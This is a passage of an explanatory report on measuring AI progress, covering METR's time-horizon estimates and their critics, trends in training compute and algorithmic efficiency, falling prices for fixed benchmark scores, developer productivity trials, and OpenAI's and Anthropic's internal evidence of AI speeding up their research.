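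In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how much its choices affect the results (METR, 2026). It had just corrected a curve-fitting mistake that made the curves too shallow and inflated recent horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's horizon was the most sensitive to other changes because it was nearest the limit of the tasks.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
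|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Treat 8 hours as the longest possible task | 10–11 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for errors | 5 h 20 min |

Surprisingly, giving Opus 4.6 extra successes on short tasks lowers its 50% horizon. The formula predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallow. A shallow curve falls slowly and reaches 50% only at a very long task. When METR removed those failures, the curve became steeper. The 50% horizon fell by three hours, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

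Errors in task lengths also tend to exaggerate the longest horizons. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest estimates are therefore likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated. METR couldn't rule out any adjustment from zero to 60% for leading models.

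Leaving out the public tasks made such a difference because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of them. Most of that handful are research problems in machine learning, and on one of these its success rate was 100%, up from zero for its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Evidently a few tasks can change a leading model's measured horizon by hours even if the model wasn't trained on them.

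*How to game the METR plot* had made a similar objection to the original tasks. Only 14 tasks fell in the range that decided the leading models' horizons, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's score noticeably. Most of the 14 were security puzzles and machine-learning problems, which AI companies were already training their models to solve. The essay warns that the chart measures the skills these companies care about most, so the trend may not hold for other work. It doesn't accuse the companies of training for METR's chart.

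These problems affect the length of the horizon much more than its growth. Even the lowest figure in the table, 5 hours 20 minutes, is only 1.2 doublings below METR's main estimate, while the series covers nearly 15 doublings. An error that applies only to recent models could still change how much growth appears to have accelerated. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of METR's author, has warned that if METR has systematically misjudged the lengths of its long tasks, it may also have misjudged the acceleration of 2025.

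### Who the humans were

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticises the tasks and also argues that METR based its results on a very small and biased sample of its researchers' peers. If those people were unusually fast or slow, the hours on the chart would not be typical of human programmers in general.

METR largely accepts that its task times apply to a particular kind of worker. It says that most of the people it hired had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. It also thinks its times are probably too long for someone who already knows the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours.

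Witkin's objection is weaker when applied to the trend. If every human completion time were three times too long, correcting them would cut every model's horizon to a third but leave the doubling time unchanged. The trend would change only if the proportional error varied with task length, for example if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. That would make long tasks look shorter than they are and understate the growth.

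*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) tested some of these possibilities. The reanalysis allowed for uncertainty in human times, which METR treats as exact. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis couldn't test whether stronger people did the harder tasks, because METR hasn't published the necessary data.

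### Clean tasks and real jobs

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. A program scores them, so they need a definite right answer and leave little room for judgement. According to METR's own list of differences from real tasks, which Witkin quotes, the AI never has to cooperate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to use a scarce resource sparingly, and few tasks have severe consequences for a single mistake.

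METR agrees that this limits what the horizon means. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse in later work where METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR's author also thinks the problem is hard to avoid, because any task that a program can score can be used for reinforcement learning, and AI companies train extensively on such tasks. To write automatically scored tasks that don't overstate real-world performance, METR would have to make them more realistic than the companies' training tasks.

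He also acknowledges that METR mostly writes tasks that current models can't do but might manage within a year or two. As with any new benchmark, this can make progress look more recent than it was. Including tasks as short as one second reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50% threshold because a programmer who failed half the time would be little use on many jobs. He adds that a model that has nearly exhausted METR's tasks at 50% still has plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours, compared with 16 hours or more at 50%. Naam also cites records from inside OpenAI and Google, where models reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 and 9 minutes.

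METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the choice of threshold affects the horizon's length more than its growth rate. But METR's author acknowledges that the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, because the fit has only two adjustable numbers per model. A 99% horizon would be a better test of reliability, but measuring it would take about 300 varied tasks for each range of lengths, almost all free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would fail too often to have a 99% horizon.

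The objections therefore do little to weaken the finding that the horizon has grown for well-defined, checkable work. They apply much more strongly to the idea that a 16-hour horizon lets an employer hand AI two days of any programmer's work. METR's author also rejects that idea, and adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can automate.

### Beyond the end of the scale

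Once models reached 16 hours, METR needed either longer tasks or another measure. Longer tasks are expensive because timing three people on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of professional work, and some may not finish. Projects that last weeks also tend to involve working with other people, which METR's tasks don't.

In July 2026 METR tried comparing costs instead. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The AI is the cheaper choice only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction cost about $2,500 in human work, though it considered this figure very uncertain.

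Six AI models then tried to improve on a version from March 2026, each with a budget of up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no real progress. The newer GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. This measure has no upper limit and gives credit for partial improvement, but it can't measure progress before 2025, since even GPT-5 scored zero.

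METR extended its time-horizon tasks in November. The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report evidence from public models on skills that could speed up AI research, and conclude that these skills are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

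The models were weaker where success depended on judgement. In one task they designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long argued that benchmarks overstate AI's practical effects, welcomed the use of more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

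## Computing power, better methods and falling costs

Developers can improve a model by training it with more computation or by using computation more efficiently. If AI progress sped up after December 2023, at least one of the two probably began growing faster as well. Computation is easier to measure than capability, because an arithmetic operation was the same unit in 2012 as in 2026.

### Training compute since AlexNet

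Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model it is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model reads a token, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more operations. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Most companies no longer publish these numbers, so outsiders often estimate compute from the number of chips and the length of the training run.

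Epoch AI has compute estimates for 428 notable models. The table shows the largest training run on Epoch's list over time, with growth rates calculated from the estimates.

| Period | Largest run at start and end (operations) | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to September 2016 | AlexNet (4.7 × 10¹⁷) to Google's translation system GNMT (6.6 × 10²¹) | 14,000-fold | 11-fold |
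| September 2016 to May 2020 | GNMT to GPT-3 (3.1 × 10²³) | 47-fold | 2.9-fold |
| May 2020 to December 2023 | GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra (5.0 × 10²⁵) | 160-fold | 4.2-fold |
| December 2023 to July 2025 | Gemini Ultra to xAI's Grok 4 (5.0 × 10²⁶) | 10-fold | 4.3-fold |

The record grew fastest in the first four years, when researchers moved from a pair of graphics processors to much larger groups of chips. Since 2020 it has grown a little over fourfold a year, with no visible change in pace in December 2023. Epoch AI's own trend for the largest language models is slightly faster, at fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

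Grok 4 is still the largest run for which Epoch AI gives a figure, but outsiders have guessed at the computing power used to train the models of 2026. *My picture of the present in AI* calculates $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ operations, supposing that a company trained on about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months at 40% of their top speed. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* uses the same figure and says it probably applies to Claude Mythos. If so, the largest run has still grown only about fourfold a year since Gemini Ultra.

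On that estimate, 96% of the growth in raw operations since AlexNet came after December 2023, because Gemini Ultra's training run was 4% as large as the biggest of 2026. Measured in factors of ten, the share is 15%, because the largest training run grew by 8.0 factors of ten between AlexNet and Gemini Ultra and by 1.4 afterwards. If a company has since trained a larger model in line with Epoch AI's trend, the share rises to about 21%, which is what perfectly steady growth would give.

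Most of the growth in training compute came from higher spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, so cheaper computation accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.4. That fits its separate finding that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. The supply of AI chips grew fastest in 2023, just before the three-year window, when the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. That rate has been about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

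### What ten times more compute buys

Which of the two shares matters more depends on how much additional compute improves a model. Researchers call the regular relationships they have found scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error $L$ falls with training compute $C$ roughly as

$$L = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

where $C_0$ is a constant. The error here is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the error by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, which is a fall of 11%. The next 11% takes another tenfold increase. Halving the error takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much compute, and at fivefold growth a year that would take between eight and nine years. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since nobody can predict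 text perfectly, and later versions include a minimum error that no amount of compute removes.

Test scores follow a similar pattern. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. A tenfold increase in training compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro by 0.79, after adjusting for release date and developer. A model that scores 50% would therefore reach 69% with ten times the compute, 83% with a hundred times and 91% with a thousand times. The gain from each tenfold increase shrinks from 19 points to 14 to 8.

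Under laws like these, the raw number of operations is a poor measure of capability. Ten times as much compute cut error by the same proportion whether a developer went from $10^{20}$ operations to $10^{21}$ or from $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$. The 15–21% share therefore deserves more weight than the 96%.

### Getting more from each operation

DeepMind's models Gopher and Chinchilla used nearly the same training compute, but Chinchilla did better on most tests. Gopher had 280 billion weights. Chinchilla had a quarter as many and trained on over four times as much text, which turned out to be a better way to divide the same budget. Researchers call such gains algorithmic progress, meaning that a developer can get the same result with less compute. If a new method needs a tenth of the compute that an old one did, a training run that uses it has ten times as much *effective* compute:

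$$\text{effective compute} = \text{efficiency gain} \times \text{training compute}$$

One way to estimate the rate is to choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least compute at successive dates, and measure how fast that minimum fell. Another is to fit a formula that relates performance to compute and release date across many models.

Anson Ho and colleagues published the first such estimate for language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They found that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7-fold a year. Newer estimates vary enormously.

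| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho's 2025 paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5-fold | – |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 60-fold | – |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) | 2.2-fold | – |
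| Ho's overall guess, February 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The figure for Mertens and colleagues is a yearly rate, calculated from their result of a 7.5-fold gain between two periods whose midpoints are about 19 months apart. Ho's guess comes from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, his review of the evidence for Epoch AI.

Comparing individual models can produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that gain were repeated every month, it would compound to $5^{12}$, or about 244 million-fold, a year. The estimate from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, averages such rates at different levels of performance, so it depends on the averaging method. Ho's review lists 16-fold as the median and 20-fold as the overall guess of Aaron Scher, who wrote the MIRI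 estimate.

The statistical approach relies on doubtful assumptions instead. Ho's 2025 paper assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimated rate as much as nine times too high. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency even within companies. After they allowed for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th.

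Some of the measured efficiency also comes from larger models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of Google's language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, so distillation can match an existing model with little extra compute but doesn't by itself produce a better one. Ho suspects that better training data, including text written by other models, accounts for more of the progress than new algorithms do.

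### When old inventions keep paying

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives another reason to doubt that the rates measure a steady flow of new ideas. Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new kinds of network with increasing amounts of compute. At $10^{15}$ operations, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the mid-2010s. At $3 \times 10^{16}$ operations it was 26 times as efficient, although neither design had changed.

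Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to the largest models of 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade. This is the product of about 350 for the switch to transformers, 3.7 for Chinchilla's better balance of weights and text, and 2.6 for improvements that help equally at every scale. For small models, the total might be only 20-fold. The estimate relies on an enormous extrapolation, from experiments below $10^{18}$ operations to models trained with $10^{23}$, and the experiments didn't test improvements in data or in later stages of training.

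If the finding holds, "algorithmic progress" may be fast in a period with few inventions. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how someone comparing new models with a fixed old design would see the gap widen every year and could mistake this for a series of new algorithms. The transformer dates from 2017 and Chinchilla from 2022, so progress after December 2023 would partly come from earlier work.

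Mertens and colleagues also attribute most of the best models' performance, 80–90%, to the scale of compute. But the best early model in their comparison is Meta's Llama 2 70B, although GPT-4 was already available and far stronger. They estimate that the top models' compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, whereas Epoch AI's estimates imply that GPT-4.5 used only ten times as much as GPT-4. Among the strongest models available, compute therefore probably explains less of the improvement than they found. Their data also end in March 2025, when few reasoning models had been released.

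Even with the highest estimates of efficiency gains, less than half of the growth in effective compute since 2012, counted in tenfold increases, came in the last three years. Suppose training compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold from 2012 to December 2023, so that effective compute grew 15-fold a year. For more than half of the tenfold increases to have come in the following three years, effective compute would have had to grow about 25,000-fold a year. If efficiency gains had jumped to 60-fold a year in December 2023, effective compute would have grown 300-fold a year, and those three years would account for 36% of the tenfold increases. With Ho's guess that efficiency grew tenfold a year, they would account for 28%.

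### From reading text to practising problems

Companies began to spend much more on reinforcement learning, which trains reasoning models, and on letting models work for longer before answering. This change best matches the faster progress on Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon, but calculations like those above mostly leave it out. There is too little public data on this spending to measure a trend. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes reasoning models as being as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. According to Ho, early reasoning models were worth roughly a tenfold increase in training compute on GPQA and MATH.

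OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Each earlier GPT generation had been about 100 times larger than the last, and another such step would have required $10^{27}$ operations, according to the news site Transformer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to the company's focus on reinforcement learning and other training that follows next-word prediction. OpenAI's total spending on computation for research was still projected to rise, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, partly because experiments also need compute.

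A shift like this can produce a burst of growth that increases in total compute can't sustain. Suppose a company's total training compute rises fivefold every year, and the share it spends on reinforcement learning goes from 1% to 10% to 50%. Reinforcement learning then gets 50 times more compute in the first year and 25 times more in the second. If the share stays at 50%, it gets only five times more in the third, so the extra growth stops, although the company keeps the abilities it has gained.

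The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning already takes a lot of compute for the improvement it brings. In charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1, using about 100 times more compute at answer time raised the model's score on the AIME mathematics contest from around 20% to around 80%. Using about 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it from around 33% to around 66%. Ord calculated that at that rate, going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times more compute. He concluded that training mainly helps by teaching models to make use of longer answers, so the gains require extra compute every time a user asks a question.

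Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but questions the figure of 10,000. OpenAI's charts had no numbers on their compute axes, and the slopes rest on a few points from one model. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one later comparison, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older one. The cost of reaching a given level of performance also falls quickly once a model has first reached it. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Each token cost more with GPT-5.2, but the total cost still fell by about two-thirds.

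Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether METR's time horizons had grown only because companies were paying for longer runs. It capped the cost of each run and recalculated the trend. Strict caps excluded some models, but the doubling time stayed at around three months. Models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make the costs look too low. Still, higher spending per task doesn't seem to be the main reason for the growth.

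The faster pace has also lasted longer than a brief burst would. In November 2026, more than two years after the first reasoning models, the best score on Epoch AI's index was still rising at the faster rate. This could still be a one-off shift, because a shift spread over several years would look like a faster trend until it ended, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of their training compute now goes to reinforcement learning.

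A jump in spending may also explain why some individual models are ahead. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks this could plausibly explain Claude Mythos, which cost users about five times as much as Anthropic's previous model and may have been about five times as large. Anthropic could hardly repeat such an increase every few months.

The leading companies can temporarily increase their computing power faster than the world's supply of AI chips grows by taking a larger share of that supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Raising that share towards 100% could multiply their compute by three to five at most. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that after that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total.

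### The falling price of a given score

While companies spend more to reach new levels of performance, the price of any level already reached falls very fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell 47% a quarter on average, or 13-fold a year. By their comparison, it fell four times faster than the price of DNA sequencing and six times faster than the price of computation.

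Their main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, the test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could reach that score for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents, a more than 700-fold drop. That is unusually steep, since at the average rate the price would have fallen less than 50-fold in that time.

Prices fall fastest for newly reached scores, at 66% a quarter, but the rate drops to 32% two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to offer a new level of performance can charge extra until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than technical advances. Prices for mathematics fell faster (16- to 19-fold a year) than those for games (7- to 10-fold).

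Better chips account for only a small part of the fall in prices, since their performance per dollar rises by about half each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year. After allowing for hardware and competition, it attributed about threefold a year to more efficient algorithms. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score.

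These prices probably overstate how much cheaper useful work has become. Small distilled models do especially well on benchmarks but tend to be less dependable elsewhere. AI companies may also charge less than their costs while investors cover the losses. The price of an answer also leaves out what the customer pays for failed attempts and for somebody to check the result, and those costs may fall much more slowly.

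There is also little sign that prices began falling faster. Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) has detailed measurements only from 2023 onward, but coarser evidence suggests a similar rate since November 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available. At that rate, prices fall a thousandfold roughly every two years and eight months.

None of this directly improves on the best results. GPT-5.6 Luna's 75% only matched the 75% reached in early 2025. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes how people can pay for more reasoning to get a better result today, and how the same result soon becomes much cheaper.

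Lower prices can also help a developer do something for the first time, because the same budget buys more attempts. OpenAI spent several million dollars running about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. If prices had been 13 times higher, that budget would have paid for fewer than 800. If the price of such work fell at the average rate, which nobody has shown, a proof that cost $3 million in September 2026 would cost about $18,000 two years later. Many more people could then afford to try problems of that size, including ones that no AI company would choose for an announcement.

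## AI at work: company records, trials and revenue

Benchmarks measure AI on prepared tasks. At work, the instructions may be vague, the tools may fail, and a person has to check the result. A randomised trial is the most reliable way to measure how much AI helps under those conditions. By 2026, however, METR was struggling to run one because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

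### Timing experienced programmers

METR ran its first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, in the first half of 2025. It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for about five years on average. The programmers listed 246 jobs they already needed to do, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. For each job, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. If the programmers had chosen for themselves, they might have used AI mainly for the easy jobs, which would have made it look more helpful than it was. When they could use AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

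The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but jobs took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed AI had saved them about 20% of their time. They accepted fewer than half of its suggestions and spent time checking and correcting its work. They also knew their projects very well, so the result may not hold for someone new to a project.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and over 800 tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) estimates that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the newcomers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

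METR itself doubted these estimates. Some programmers refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who did join, 30–50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. For example, a programmer might have eight two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up and two four-hour tasks that it cuts to one hour each. AI would save 6 of her 24 hours, or 25%, but if she kept the two long tasks out of the trial, it would measure no saving.

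METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Hours are hard to count, too, when a programmer starts an agent and works on something else until it finishes. METR concluded that AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but the trial couldn't show by how much.

### What OpenAI's agents finish

AI companies can study their own staff without asking anyone to give up AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, describes how the company uses an AI classifier to review records of work that researchers have handed to coding agents. The classifier judges whether the agent succeeded and estimates how long a person would have needed. OpenAI leaves out cases where the outcome is uncertain.

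In November, OpenAI published an update under the same main title, with these estimates of how often agents succeeded on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied widely by kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that they also successfully answered 72% of technical questions and completed 29% of jobs building environments for training and testing models. In broader categories, the rates between August and October were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure,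 according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

With differences this large, a change in the mix of tasks can raise the overall success rate even if the agents don't improve. If 20% of the tasks researchers gave agents were monitoring and 80% were code for running models, the figures above would give an overall rate of 36%. With 60% monitoring and 40% code, it would be 57%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that a change in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise. Such a change could also hide progress, because researchers who trust agents more may give them harder work of the same length.

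Researchers are using agents more. At list prices, the median researcher used about $600 of agent time a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. Agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Of 28 researchers OpenAI asked, 27 said they would rather work with its newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model.

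The agents contributed much less to the most important ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers on the first stage of training credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea had started to work only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

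### Nine minutes or several hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that records like these contradict METR's time-horizon chart. By his figures, AI succeeds 80% of the time on real work tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. When he projected the chart's task lengths from index scores, he got roughly nine and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

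Part of that gap may arise because METR and the companies timed tasks differently. METR mostly timed skilled people who were new to the project. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long "a human" would need, and if that means one of OpenAI's own researchers, the times would be much shorter for the same work. Naam acknowledges that an expert could be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. A tenfold correction would shrink his gaps to about 3.3 and 4.1 times, which is around two doublings, or seven to eight months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. A threefold correction would leave gaps of 11 and 14 times, so timing may explain anywhere from a little to most of the difference.

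Naam also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But bad tasks matter more at 80% success than at 50%. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

As a rough check, the table below shows the results of fitting an S-shaped curve like METR's to OpenAI's published success rates for the two task lengths, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the ranges.

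| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| Length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| Length at 80%, if a tenth of tasks are impossible | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |

The 80% lengths are rough because they are far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data. Still, the table reproduces both of Naam's findings, the short tasks and the slow growth at 80% success. The slow growth depends heavily on the success threshold. At 50%, the task length doubled about every five months, only a little slower than on METR's benchmark. At 80%, assuming that a tenth of the tasks are impossible halves the doubling time.

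If the gap stayed at 33-fold, the real-world horizon would be five doublings behind the benchmark but would grow just as fast. Naam agrees that exponential growth can close such gaps quickly, but he argues that this one has been widening. His evidence comes from OpenAI's records for June to October, and the mix of tasks may have changed during that short period. Google published figures for only one period, so they can't show a trend.

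Naam's point about the level is more convincing. If someone gives an OpenAI agent three hours of work and doesn't supervise it, the result will be unfinished or wrong more than half the time. The agent may still be worth using if checking the result takes ten minutes, but probably not if it takes two hours.

### Anthropic's faster year

METR found stronger evidence of a recent change of pace at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 people. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

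METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. An earlier Anthropic document had put the speed-up at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hadn't yet released.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI help but considered that number very uncertain. If the pace went from one unit a year to two, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit. Most of the help came from AI working as an assistant. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role at first, in late 2025.

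Outsiders can't check that 80%. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter thezvi quotes the published version at length. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists among the missing parts a breakdown of progress into computing power, data and algorithms, which readers would need to judge the cause. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

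METR also listed reasons it might have overestimated the change. The index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data.

### How productive the researchers would have to be

Staff at Anthropic report much larger gains than the index shows. In February 2026, its researchers' median estimate was that Claude Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity, according to Todd. The average estimate was a fourfold gain for Claude Mythos Preview and about twelvefold for the newest internal model in October.

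METR considered the October polls very weak evidence. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, its wording and the difficulty people have in judging such things. Programmers in METR's own trial thought they needed 80% of the usual time but needed 119%, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce a twelvefold estimate only to eightfold. But the trial covered single jobs with a clear end, and people may misjudge months of research by much more.

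Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. In discussing this figure, METR's Thomas Kwa considers what happens if other work is a strict bottleneck. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and every project needs the same amount of other work as before, she could complete only twice as many projects even if coding took no time. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that the other work also sped up, or that much of the new code contributes less than the old code did.

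There is a reason to expect individual gains to be larger than a company's. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how productive Anthropic's researchers would have to be if AI had really doubled the company's pace. Better methods account for only part of progress and larger training runs for the rest. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra works with a range of 2 to 3. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so she assumes

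$$\text{speed of discovery} \propto \sqrt{L \times K}$$

where $L$ is research labour and $K$ is computing power for experiments. With no extra computing power, tripling the speed takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her rough estimate to about ten.

That is close to the staff's twelvefold, but hard to reconcile with what others estimated a few months earlier. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the true gain in labour from Claude Mythos Preview at about 1.55-fold, with low confidence. By Cotra's formula, that would speed up discovery by only a quarter. If both estimates are right, the gain in labour rose from about 1.55-fold to about tenfold in roughly half a year. It seems at least as likely that the early estimate was too low,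 that the formula overstates how much labour is needed, or that something besides AI contributed more than METR believes.

### Money, machines or AI help

Critics of the METR report think spending may explain the speed-up. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* describes the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute was not the cause, but companies also use computing power for experiments, hire people and buy data.

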